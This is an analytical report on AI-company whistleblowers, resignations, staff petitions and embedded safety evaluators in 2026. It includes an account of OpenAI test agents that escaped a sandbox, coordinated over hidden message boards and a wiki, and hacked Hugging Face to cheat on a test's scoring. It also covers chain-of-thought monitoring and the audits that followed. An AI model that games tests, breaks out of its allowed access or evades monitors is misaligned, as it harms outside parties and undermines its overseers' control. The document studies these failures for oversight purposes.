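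Devin Kim is suing xAI over his dismissal in the same month. Kim joined Elon Musk's company in April 2024, when it had around thirty employees, and was promoted that December. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) in a California state court on 9 June. According to the complaint, he repeatedly warned that the company's chatbot, Grok, could help people make bombs or biological weapons. He also studied its political and racial biases. The complaint says that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, called AI safety "useless" and resisted safeguards before the release of Grok 4.

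In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts, which drew worldwide coverage. Kim continued his work on bias and planned to present it to xAI's leaders in the week of 15 September. The complaint says that on 15 September Ba made several accusations against him in a meeting, withdrew them, and dismissed him anyway. If a witness or recording supports this, it would be strong evidence of pretext, because an employer with a real reason seldom needs to try several. So far this is only one side's account. xAI and SpaceX, which now owns it, did not immediately respond to questions about the suit, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*.

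The complaint is unusual in casting Musk as Kim's ally. It alleges that Musk wanted proper safety testing, that Ba ignored him, and that in August 2025 Musk had to step in after Ba misdescribed a model to avoid tests required in Europe. This account may be partly tactical, since it lets Kim argue that he was defending company policy. If the account is accurate, Musk had more to lose from a scandal than the manager who made the decision.

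Kim filed three days before SpaceX was due to hold the largest initial public offering ever, when bad news could do the company the most damage. The week before, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had announced him as its president. He may have chosen the date for effect, and the suit may raise his new employer's profile, but neither would make his allegations less true. The complaint describes Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the nonprofit and advised xAI on safety, as someone who heard Kim's warnings. A court would have to consider Hendrycks's link to Kim's new employer when weighing his evidence.

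As of early December 2026, no ruling on the reason for either dismissal seems to have become public. Kim may have the easier case to prove, because one of the California statutes he invokes presumes retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected complaint, though the employer can rebut this. He still has to show that his warnings were about conduct he reasonably thought illegal, which is why his legal complaint repeatedly links Grok's dangers to weapons and consumer protection laws.

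### Whether scrutiny prevented any of this

Reputational pressure did not prevent the dismissals of Mitchell or the three OpenAI researchers, although these were the cases where it was most likely to work. Google had already been in the news for weeks over Mitchell's closest colleague when it dismissed her. When OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang, the Hugging Face hack had already caused what the Wall Street Journal called a national panic over AI safety, and two of the three had worked on the investigation. In the inequality, p was close to 1 and q was high.

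Near-certain exposure to a hostile audience did not deter OpenAI from dismissing the researchers, whether it was retaliating or they had really broken important rules. If the dismissals were justified, publicity should not have deterred them. Either way, the company knew that it would probably be disbelieved and decided that it could withstand the reaction. Without knowing the motive, we cannot count the case as a failure of publicity to prevent *retaliation*.

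Gruendel and Kim are different because hardly anyone outside their companies had heard of them. xAI was under heavy scrutiny in September 2025, but the scrutiny was about Grok's outputs. Kim's dismissal became widely known only when he sued, almost nine months later. Public attention to a company does little to help an employee whose case is unknown, and journalists who write about a product every day may never learn that the company has dismissed the person who warned about it.

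Scrutiny may still have prevented other dismissals. The closest thing to visible evidence of this is the hundreds of OpenAI employees who signed the petition. They criticised the direction of the whole industry where their employer could see it, and most of them presumably still work there. The company might have tolerated this anyway, out of principle or because losing so many people at once would have done too much damage, but fear of bad press may have contributed.

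Mitchell, Aschenbrenner and the three researchers dismissed in 2026 had all criticised their employers, and in each case the employer's stated reason for the dismissal was how they had handled information. Companies may now find it too embarrassing to punish speech openly, so they look for a breach of some other rule when they want to remove a critic. Or people worried enough to speak out may also be more likely to copy a file or message an outsider. Either way, a researcher at a frontier developer who relies on publicity for protection is probably safer posting a harsh opinion under their own name than sending a careful document to someone outside the company.

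## Public resignations, staff petitions and the promises that followed

Employees can avoid dismissal by resigning first, or make dismissal more damaging to the company by objecting alongside hundreds of colleagues. Staff at frontier developers did both in the second half of 2026. In the same period, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside safety assessors work inside the company with almost the same access as its own employees. By early December, Anthropic had largely kept that promise, while OpenAI had delivered much less than its chief executive had offered.

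### Why leavers and large groups are hard to punish

People who resign can criticize their former employer without risking dismissal, the most obvious punishment. The company can still sue them for revealing secrets, and a private company may control when they can sell their equity. Their criticism is easier to believe than that of current staff, because few people give up a very well-paid job over a concern they don't have.

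When an employee who wants to change the company resigns, the argument ends without the employer having to dismiss them. The employee also stops seeing new test results, so their knowledge soon goes out of date. A manager who found them tiresome may be quietly pleased, unless the resignation becomes news or other people resign too.

Large groups of signatories are protected because they are expensive to replace. If each researcher costs $5 million to replace, the same invented figure as before, dismissing all 394 OpenAI employees who signed the July 2026 petition would cost almost $2 billion and stop much of the company's research. OpenAI could still dismiss one organiser for some other stated reason, and defend itself by pointing out that it had kept the other 393 signatories. Signing with many others therefore protects employees from being dismissed for signing, but gives them little protection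 for anything else they do.

A petition also shows employees how many colleagues agree with them. Someone who would never resign alone might do so with fifty others, and a rival might hire the whole team. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff openly threatened to quit together unless the board resigned, The Information reported at the time. The 2026 petition was much less confrontational.

### A petition that the bosses signed

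The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The software developer Simon Willison put the number of signatories at 1,324. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wanted society to have "the option to buy time", and noted that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* includes the full text.

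The statement was hardly dissent, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. An employee takes little risk by signing a statement that senior managers have also signed, so OpenAI's tolerance of its 394 signatories is weaker evidence of restraint than their number makes it seem.

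The petition's signers also asked Washington to act, and asked very little of the employers. That suited companies whose leaders thought a slowdown might be necessary but that none could risk going first, as described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The day after publication, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. Such statements gave later critics something to quote. Once the heads of two leading developers had accepted that AI might move too fast, neither could easily dismiss an employee's similar fear as eccentric.

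### Coxon's resignation and the September pledges

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Associated Press reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development*, The Times of Israel, 2026).

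Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. AP did not name them, and there seem to be no reports that either was punished. Another Anthropic employee put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%, according to Arab 48's *مسؤول تقارير السلامة يغادر "أوبن إيه آي"* (2026). Anthropic may have left these employees alone out of principle, but it also had practical reasons. It was preparing to sell shares, and firing someone that week would have confirmed Coxon's account of the company to an enormous audience.

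Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The Senate also took written testimony from METR's president on 30 September, but METR lists its subject as the Hugging Face hack and similar risks. Lawmakers therefore had reasons to discuss AI that month apart from Coxon's resignation.

On Saturday 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. India.com's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO's call to pace AI development* (2026) describes its three-part plan. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Companies would coordinate on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and governments would coordinate internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to the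 first part. Amodei said the access would be permanent and evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety measures, report on incidents, and assess models during training.

Altman replied the same day that committing to independent evaluators with "employee-like access" was a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same. He did not say whether the access would be permanent or what the evaluators would check, but promised more details soon. Two days later he added that progress should be slower than it could be. He called for federal safety requirements, supported independent auditors, and said companies did not need to wait for legislation to give the public some assurance, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic*.

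People in the industry came to call such an assessor an *embedded evaluator*. One could matter a great deal to dissenters, because a worried employee could raise a problem in ordinary conversation with someone who understands the technology, does not report to the employee's boss, and may be able to publish. Whether this works depends on the terms of access and publication, which neither chief executive had settled in September.

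### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI in late September. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Outsiders rely heavily on such reports, so a warning from their main author deserves some weight. That month he had posted that OpenAI was changing "significantly by the day", but that he did not know whether it was changing fast enough, according to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*

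On 3 October he explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He argued that OpenAI finds problems by releasing products and fixing what goes wrong, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes these passages. It also notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and the dismissals of the three safety researchers, which had become public two days earlier.

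Robinson wanted developers to borrow safety expertise from nuclear power and aviation, and build a new science of controlling systems that act on their own (Mediafax's *Un responsabil cu siguranța de la OpenAI a demisionat*). OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety practices and might pause training or delay a launch when safety required it. It had recently dropped the launch of a new model after researchers found safety problems in internal tests, and had suspended training of its most advanced models. But those decisions came after the Hugging Face hack and before the essay, so Robinson's resignation can't explain them.

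Nothing specific seems to have followed from his essay, perhaps partly because of what he asked for. A company can easily claim that its culture is improving, and no journalist can show that it isn't. A broken promise to admit evaluators is much easier to report, because it is clear whether they have been given a desk and a laptop.

### How employees changed Brockman's mind

The clearest account of staff pressure at OpenAI that autumn concerned political donations. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife Anna donated to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political group that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). The group opposes rules it thinks would unduly constrain AI development. It had said the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026.

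OpenAI said the donation was personal. Many employees saw it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and they pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, about it at a tense meeting in May, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, strategy chief Jason Kwon showed staff a blog post on AI policy before OpenAI published it, according to Semafor's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). In it, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for the company. Some employees were reassured, though Transformer disputed how candid the company was being.

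Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how the super PAC kept reflecting on OpenAI. He had given $25 million and had no plans to give more "at this time". *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes the message, which the New York Times had obtained. Employees had warned management that the donations were hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive staff to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's summary of Semafor's account, *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026).

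This is good evidence that the staff channel can work without much help from the press. Brockman never announced his decision publicly, and the New York Times revealed it only on 30 September, more than three months after he had told employees, so he cannot have been trying to impress the general public. In his message, he also said he was concerned about the company's reputation and the distraction among staff, which executives rarely admit so plainly.

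Semafor's word "forced" may still be too strong. The second payment was due in the first quarter of 2026 but had not arrived by the end of that quarter, so Brockman may have had doubts before the May meeting. That month he told an interviewer that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. His promise allowed him to donate later and did not take back any money already given to Leading the Future, which had announced more than $100 million in backing. In October the group was still spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to a Reuters report that Business Standard published as *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

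The concession was also easy for OpenAI as a business. Brockman kept $25 million of his own money, and no product was delayed. Staff who had criticized him got a real change in the practice they had complained about, but that practice had little to do with whether to train or release a model.

### What the evaluators got

Anthropic acted on its pledge after 33 days, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff could share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). OpenAI took 65 days, announcing agreements on 16 November with the research organisations Apollo Research,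 METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Its own assessments, with no veto and only narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, after OpenAI has redacted confidential evidence |
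| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The OpenAI agreements are useful, but they are contracts to investigate particular subjects. Apollo sent six people for four months, and Transluce agreed to six weeks, with a longer visit planned for 2027. As Zvi points out, none of the four is there to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, although that was the first purpose Amodei had listed. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment and asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower.

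The evaluators also cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss problems with one another. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. On 8 November, Apollo wrote that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access" (Apollo Research). Eight days later it announced a four-month visit during which OpenAI would choose which employees Apollo could speak to.

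Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what employees, including dissenters, tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers switched off a monitoring system for a weekend, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no logs. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would learn that information is missing, but not that it concerns a monitoring system.

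METR has stronger publication rights at Anthropic than Apollo has at OpenAI. Anthropic can demand redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what was removed. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI can remove the evidence behind a conclusion, and may withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

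Even OpenAI had made some progress. From 21 July to 11 August, before either pledge, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its monitoring of AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). The November terms are better than that, and look poor mainly in comparison with Altman's promise, which he had no obligation to make.

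Anthropic's arrangement also has weaknesses. It places six evaluators among about 5,300 employees. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, adding that they would spend most of their time keeping up. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators choose and place inside large banks, but Anthropic chose METR itself. The arrangement also bans sharing architecture, and some OpenAI staff feared that a change of architecture would hide a model's reasoning. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when they are important, after an internal approval (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*).

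In October 2026, METR did at least publish an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Boise State Public Radio reported that the speed-up was substantial enough to worry people in the field, so the assessment was hardly promotional. But METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and it would probably have published some of its later work without the September pledge.

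### Apollo's complaint

In early December, less than three weeks after the agreements, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more (Infobae).

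Both descriptions could be accurate. The run uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" described the material as the complete training trajectory of a forthcoming frontier model, according to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026). That may be an enormous amount of data and still exclude other models and training stages.

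Under its agreement, Apollo is supposed to assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Records of one training run are directly relevant to the first claim and may help with the last, but they can't show what models did later when OpenAI's staff used them for real work. Von Arx's group, Nightingale, predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

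Neither side has identified a particular request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to tell whether Apollo has reached a firm limit or the two are still negotiating. OpenAI had announced that Apollo would receive "selected" released and unreleased models, as well as training data and records of interventions, but that wording gives OpenAI wide discretion over which models to share. Chen makes a fair point that a public complaint halfway through talks puts pressure on one side. But Apollo has little other leverage, because it can't compel OpenAI to share anything and would gain little from an inconclusive report.

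The complaint also embarrassed OpenAI more than an ordinary contract dispute would have. N1's *AI istraživači tvrde da im OpenAI ograničava provjeru sigurnosti njegovih modela* explains that OpenAI's leaders argue the industry can regulate itself, partly by inviting independent evaluators into its laboratories. An evaluator who says this access is too limited weakens that argument just as control of Congress is about to change. It is too early to know whether OpenAI will widen access. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, says that evaluators were already negotiating over small improvements in the week he left, and that he asked colleagues why, given what Altman had promised.

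### Other reasons to make the promises

Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned, but the public evidence doesn't show whether the resignation influenced it. Amodei had already signed the July petition, and he said in the essay that he had become worried because AI's progress had accelerated since about the summer. METR had also spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring systems by March. He could well have planned the essay before Coxon posted anything, though Coxon's audience of 100 million may have affected when it appeared or how far it went.

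Altman's pledge is easier to connect with reputation, because he made it within hours of a rival's. If OpenAI had stayed silent, every researcher choosing between the two companies would have had a reason to prefer Anthropic. The mechanism Wiblin describes, fear of losing staff to a more careful-looking competitor, predicts this sort of quick imitation. It also predicts vague promises, because a short promise can match a rival's on the day and the company can settle the difficult details later, when fewer people are watching. Altman, who had been talking about slowing down since July, may also have sincerely agreed with Amodei.

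By mid-October six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary code in which they agreed to work with independent auditors. OpenAI linked its November agreements to the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* treats this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, but OpenAI said only that the work would "also support" its commitments. Still, what OpenAI delivered fits the Accord rather well, because a few narrow contracts can satisfy a promise to use independent auditors but not a promise of employee-like access.

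Fear of legislation probably had the same effect, since a working system of private evaluation is a good argument against a compulsory one. California sued OpenAI in the week the company announced the agreements, alleging that the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The parties had already been negotiating for weeks, so the suit did not cause the agreements, though OpenAI may have expected it.

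Anthropic filed to sell shares eleven days after announcing METR's access, and OpenAI is preparing a sale too. Outside evaluators might reassure investors, but their findings might also alarm them, and a company that cared only about its share price would have kept a veto over publication. Reuters had reported that both developers originally sought considerable control over publication, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic gave up the veto shortly before the period when bad news could harm it most, which suggests that its leaders either believed in outside evaluation or valued their reputation for safety more than a share sale undisturbed by bad news.

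### How much staff the companies stood to lose

The threat of losing people made at least some executives nervous, but there is little evidence of how many left. Mint names ten senior people besides Robinson who left OpenAI in 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Joshua Achiam, who had criticised the Right to Warn letter two years earlier and had since become chief futurist. But the list also includes the chief operating officer and the heads of revenue and marketing, and it does not give anyone's reasons for leaving. Nobody has published data on departure rates, refused job offers or lost customers that could be used to estimate L.

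Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was among the longest-serving people at OpenAI. That could mean many of his colleagues had left, or only that the company had hired thousands since he joined.

Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven current OpenAI staff gave more than $215,000 of their own money, about $31,000 each on average, to Guardrails Alliance, a rival to the super PAC that Brockman had funded. They gave it in July, after he had told staff he was stopping his donations, which suggests that his concession had not satisfied them. The total is less than a hundredth of the $25 million that Brockman withheld, so it could not have changed many elections, but people who give that much to oppose their own president might leave over something worse.

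Coxon left the AI industry altogether instead of joining a competitor. Anthropic lost a researcher without a rival gaining one, so his departure did not put Anthropic behind in the race he was warning about. If other disillusioned researchers also leave the industry, each company will bear the loss more easily than if those researchers all joined whichever developer seemed most careful.

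## Warnings before incidents and disclosure afterwards

Most employees who warn of a danger want their employer to act before anyone is harmed. Fear of bad publicity can encourage this only if executives expect the harm to happen, expect outsiders to hear of it, and prefer a delay to a later scandal. Accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 make it possible to compare earlier staff warnings with what the companies did and when they did it.

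### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Hundreds of AI agents were supposed to work separately in a closed environment, but they got onto the internet and together broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They took private code and credentials. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat.

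Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could ship on time, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report reprinted by DT Next. The Times had seen the messages. The employees said OpenAI added no extra security in response. An OpenAI spokesman did not dispute the exchange, but said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. He also said it needed to improve its security faster.

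The employees had identified a real gap. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company already used software to read its models' chains of thought during many training runs, but not during the tests that led to the intrusion. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. Constantin's *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (2026) reports that by late October a replay had put the figure at more than 30 hours. Both figures may overstate how much warning OpenAI would have had at the time, because they come from monitors it had since improved using what it learned from the incident. But a version of the software existed in the spring, and using it would probably not have required stopping the tests.

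The executives' answer may have looked better at the time than it does in hindsight. Employees at a company with thousands of staff raise many concerns, and reporters look for the ones that came true. The public accounts omit the dates of the emails, the names of the executives who answered, and the number of similar warnings that did not come true.

Those executives had little reputational reason to answer differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that they saw a 5% chance of a serious accident, an 80% chance that outsiders would trace it to OpenAI, and a $500 million loss if that happened. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.8 × 500 = $20 million, so they would do better financially to skip the precaution if the delay would cost more than that. Taking the precaution also meant they would certainly miss a release date within weeks, whereas a scandal was unlikely and might come after they had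 moved on.

OpenAI had further chances to act, which OpenAI lists in the technical report it published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Leaders of incident response still did not know about the board in July |
| 27 June | An alert led security staff to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
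| 5 July | Agents had taken over an internal software service | Staff took it offline and fixed some flaws; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in by an unknown AI agent | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | Investigators connected it to the Hugging Face break-in |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile unless information was not passed up to senior staff. Security staff had found the message board in June, yet OpenAI says its existence was not apparent a week later to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents. Outside pressure would not have helped at that point, because executives cannot fear a scandal over something they have not been told about. The emailed warnings did reach executives, so they failed for another reason. OpenAI concedes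 in its blog post that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but the wording in the technical report, published the same day, is "could have".

### A limited outside inquiry

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. Three researchers spent six days at its offices, interviewed nine staff members and published a 91-page analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. They took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, which they needed because the records were far too long for three people to read. One model that helped with the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken a small part in the attack, and the researchers warned that they might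 not have noticed if it misled them.

The plan was for a single two-day visit, but OpenAI let the researchers return twice, the second time because they had told the company that their data was incomplete. They had been working from about 285 records of individual agents, and then received 1,196. This may be a small case of reputational pressure improving an inquiry while it was under way, since a company has good reason to fill a gap in the evidence if it knows the gap will be published. But OpenAI may simply have wanted a better study.

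The inquiry could not determine whether OpenAI had ignored warnings. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signals from May, and nearly all the records the researchers read dated from the last week of that period. The agreement covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning but excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies (Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, although the researchers stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they pointed out. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman to ask why the data was so limited and when the board's safety committee had first heard of the breaches.

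In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next accident. They say this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, which few auditors admit, though they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator that works by invitation has to protect its reputation with both developers and the public, and protecting one can damage the other. OpenAI's staff may have felt a similar pressure after the company dismissed two colleagues who had worked on the investigation, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

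### What changed after the intrusion

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default that the on-call staff faced on 27 June, when they needed a reason to stop the test.

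These changes go well beyond a statement. OpenAI says they caused significant cost and delay to its research, and developers had seemed least likely to give way on pace. However, the same agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. Any company would want to fix that even if nobody outside knew, so publicity cannot fully explain the changes.

OpenAI's attitude changed only partly. On 3 September, barely a week after publishing its account of the accident, it released GPT-6 Astra, which the company itself described as "less monitorable", according to Blumenthal's letter. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and that a review of past activity had found other cases nobody had noticed. It paused training of its most advanced models and then said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because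 its researchers had raised security concerns.

That last decision, in September, is the clearest known case of OpenAI heeding its own staff before a model reached the public. Earlier in the year, the company had put a release date ahead of a warning about monitoring. Fear of a second scandal probably contributed to the change, but by then executives had also seen for themselves what the models could do, and state, local and federal officials were asking questions. The September warning may also have been more specific. This one decision doesn't show how the company would treat a similar warning when a rival is about to launch and no reporter is asking about safety.

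### When it pays to disclose

Once an accident has happened, the company has to decide whether to tell anyone. Admitting it costs something, which we can call D. If the company keeps quiet and outsiders find out, it suffers a larger loss, E, because people now object to the concealment as well. If r is the chance of being found out, silence is cheaper whenever

**r·E < D**

With invented values of $20 million for D and $50 million for E, the break-even point is r = 20/50, or 40%. Fear of bad publicity therefore gives a company reason to disclose first if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 40%, and to say nothing if it thinks the chance is lower.

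For the Hugging Face break-in, r was close to 1. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The FBI was involved by the time the two companies spoke, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. OpenAI came forward on 21 July, one day after making the connection. This quick admission fits the incentive for candour, but it is little evidence of what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

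Hugging Face, the victim, also limited what OpenAI could leave out later. Other AI executives were demanding details within days, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face published its own detailed account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's version less technical and noted that it omitted the instructions the company had given the agents, which only OpenAI could have supplied. But OpenAI staff volunteered at a security conference on 5 August that agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May, which outsiders would have struggled to discover.

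By contrast, OpenAI officials knew for weeks that agents had misused a German wiki for programmers, and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face incident. Starting in May, the agents made more than 15,000 edits to the wiki and used it to swap answers and ways around restrictions, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. The site was largely abandoned, so it had no security team to investigate and nobody likely to call the press. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the edits in late August. OpenAI acknowledged them on 5 September, after Reuters had published the story, and said that its disclosure practices "need to expand" (The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026)).

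This looks like an effect of the incentive to stay silent, though OpenAI disputes part of that reading. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report about it. It also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, which was broadly true, and it began publishing reports on unexpected model behaviour later that month. No available record shows who decided to wait or why. Executives overwhelmed by one emergency might postpone announcing another without meaning to hide it. Either an email proposing to keep quiet unless someone noticed or a draft announcement dated August would settle whether they meant to hide it.

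The wiki also made later incidents more likely to be discovered. Within hours of the first report, volunteers found more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Suppose a company has twelve undisclosed incidents, each with a 10% chance of discovery, and that an incident costs $50 million if discovered and $20 million if disclosed. If the discoveries are independent, silence costs an expected 12 × 0.1 × 50 = $60 million, while disclosing all twelve costs 12 × 20 = $240 million. If finding any one leads searchers to the rest, the chance that all are discovered is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, and the expected cost of silence rises to 0.72 × 12 × 50, or about $430 million. Twelve scandals at once would cost less than twelve separate ones, as would twelve admissions, but hiding incidents is still riskier when people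 know what to search for.

Employees have the same effect. Unnamed OpenAI staff confirmed to Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks (Nolan, 2026). An unnamed employee had also told TIME that related incidents "have been happening for a while", a remark Blumenthal quoted to Altman. When dozens of people know about an accident and some are willing to talk, r is high and the company does better to speak first. If they become too frightened to talk, r falls and silence becomes the better choice for the company. How a developer treats its dissenters therefore affects whether the public hears about its accidents, even those no dissenter predicted.

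A scandal is worse when people can show that the company knew about a problem, so fear of scandal also gives managers a reason not to find out about problems. They can leave a test unmonitored, or ask staff to raise worries in person rather than by email. People take the two employees' warnings seriously today because the employees put them in writing.

### OpenAI's internal security

Since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, some OpenAI staff had worried that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain details of the company's technology fairly easily. Five people told Reuters that employees had warned leaders and the board about this. Anyone with access to the company's code could see the workings of many unrelated projects. Some of those who complained concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. The Reuters report, carried by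 The Indian Express, followed the October 2026 arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He pleaded not guilty, Ifeng reported in November.

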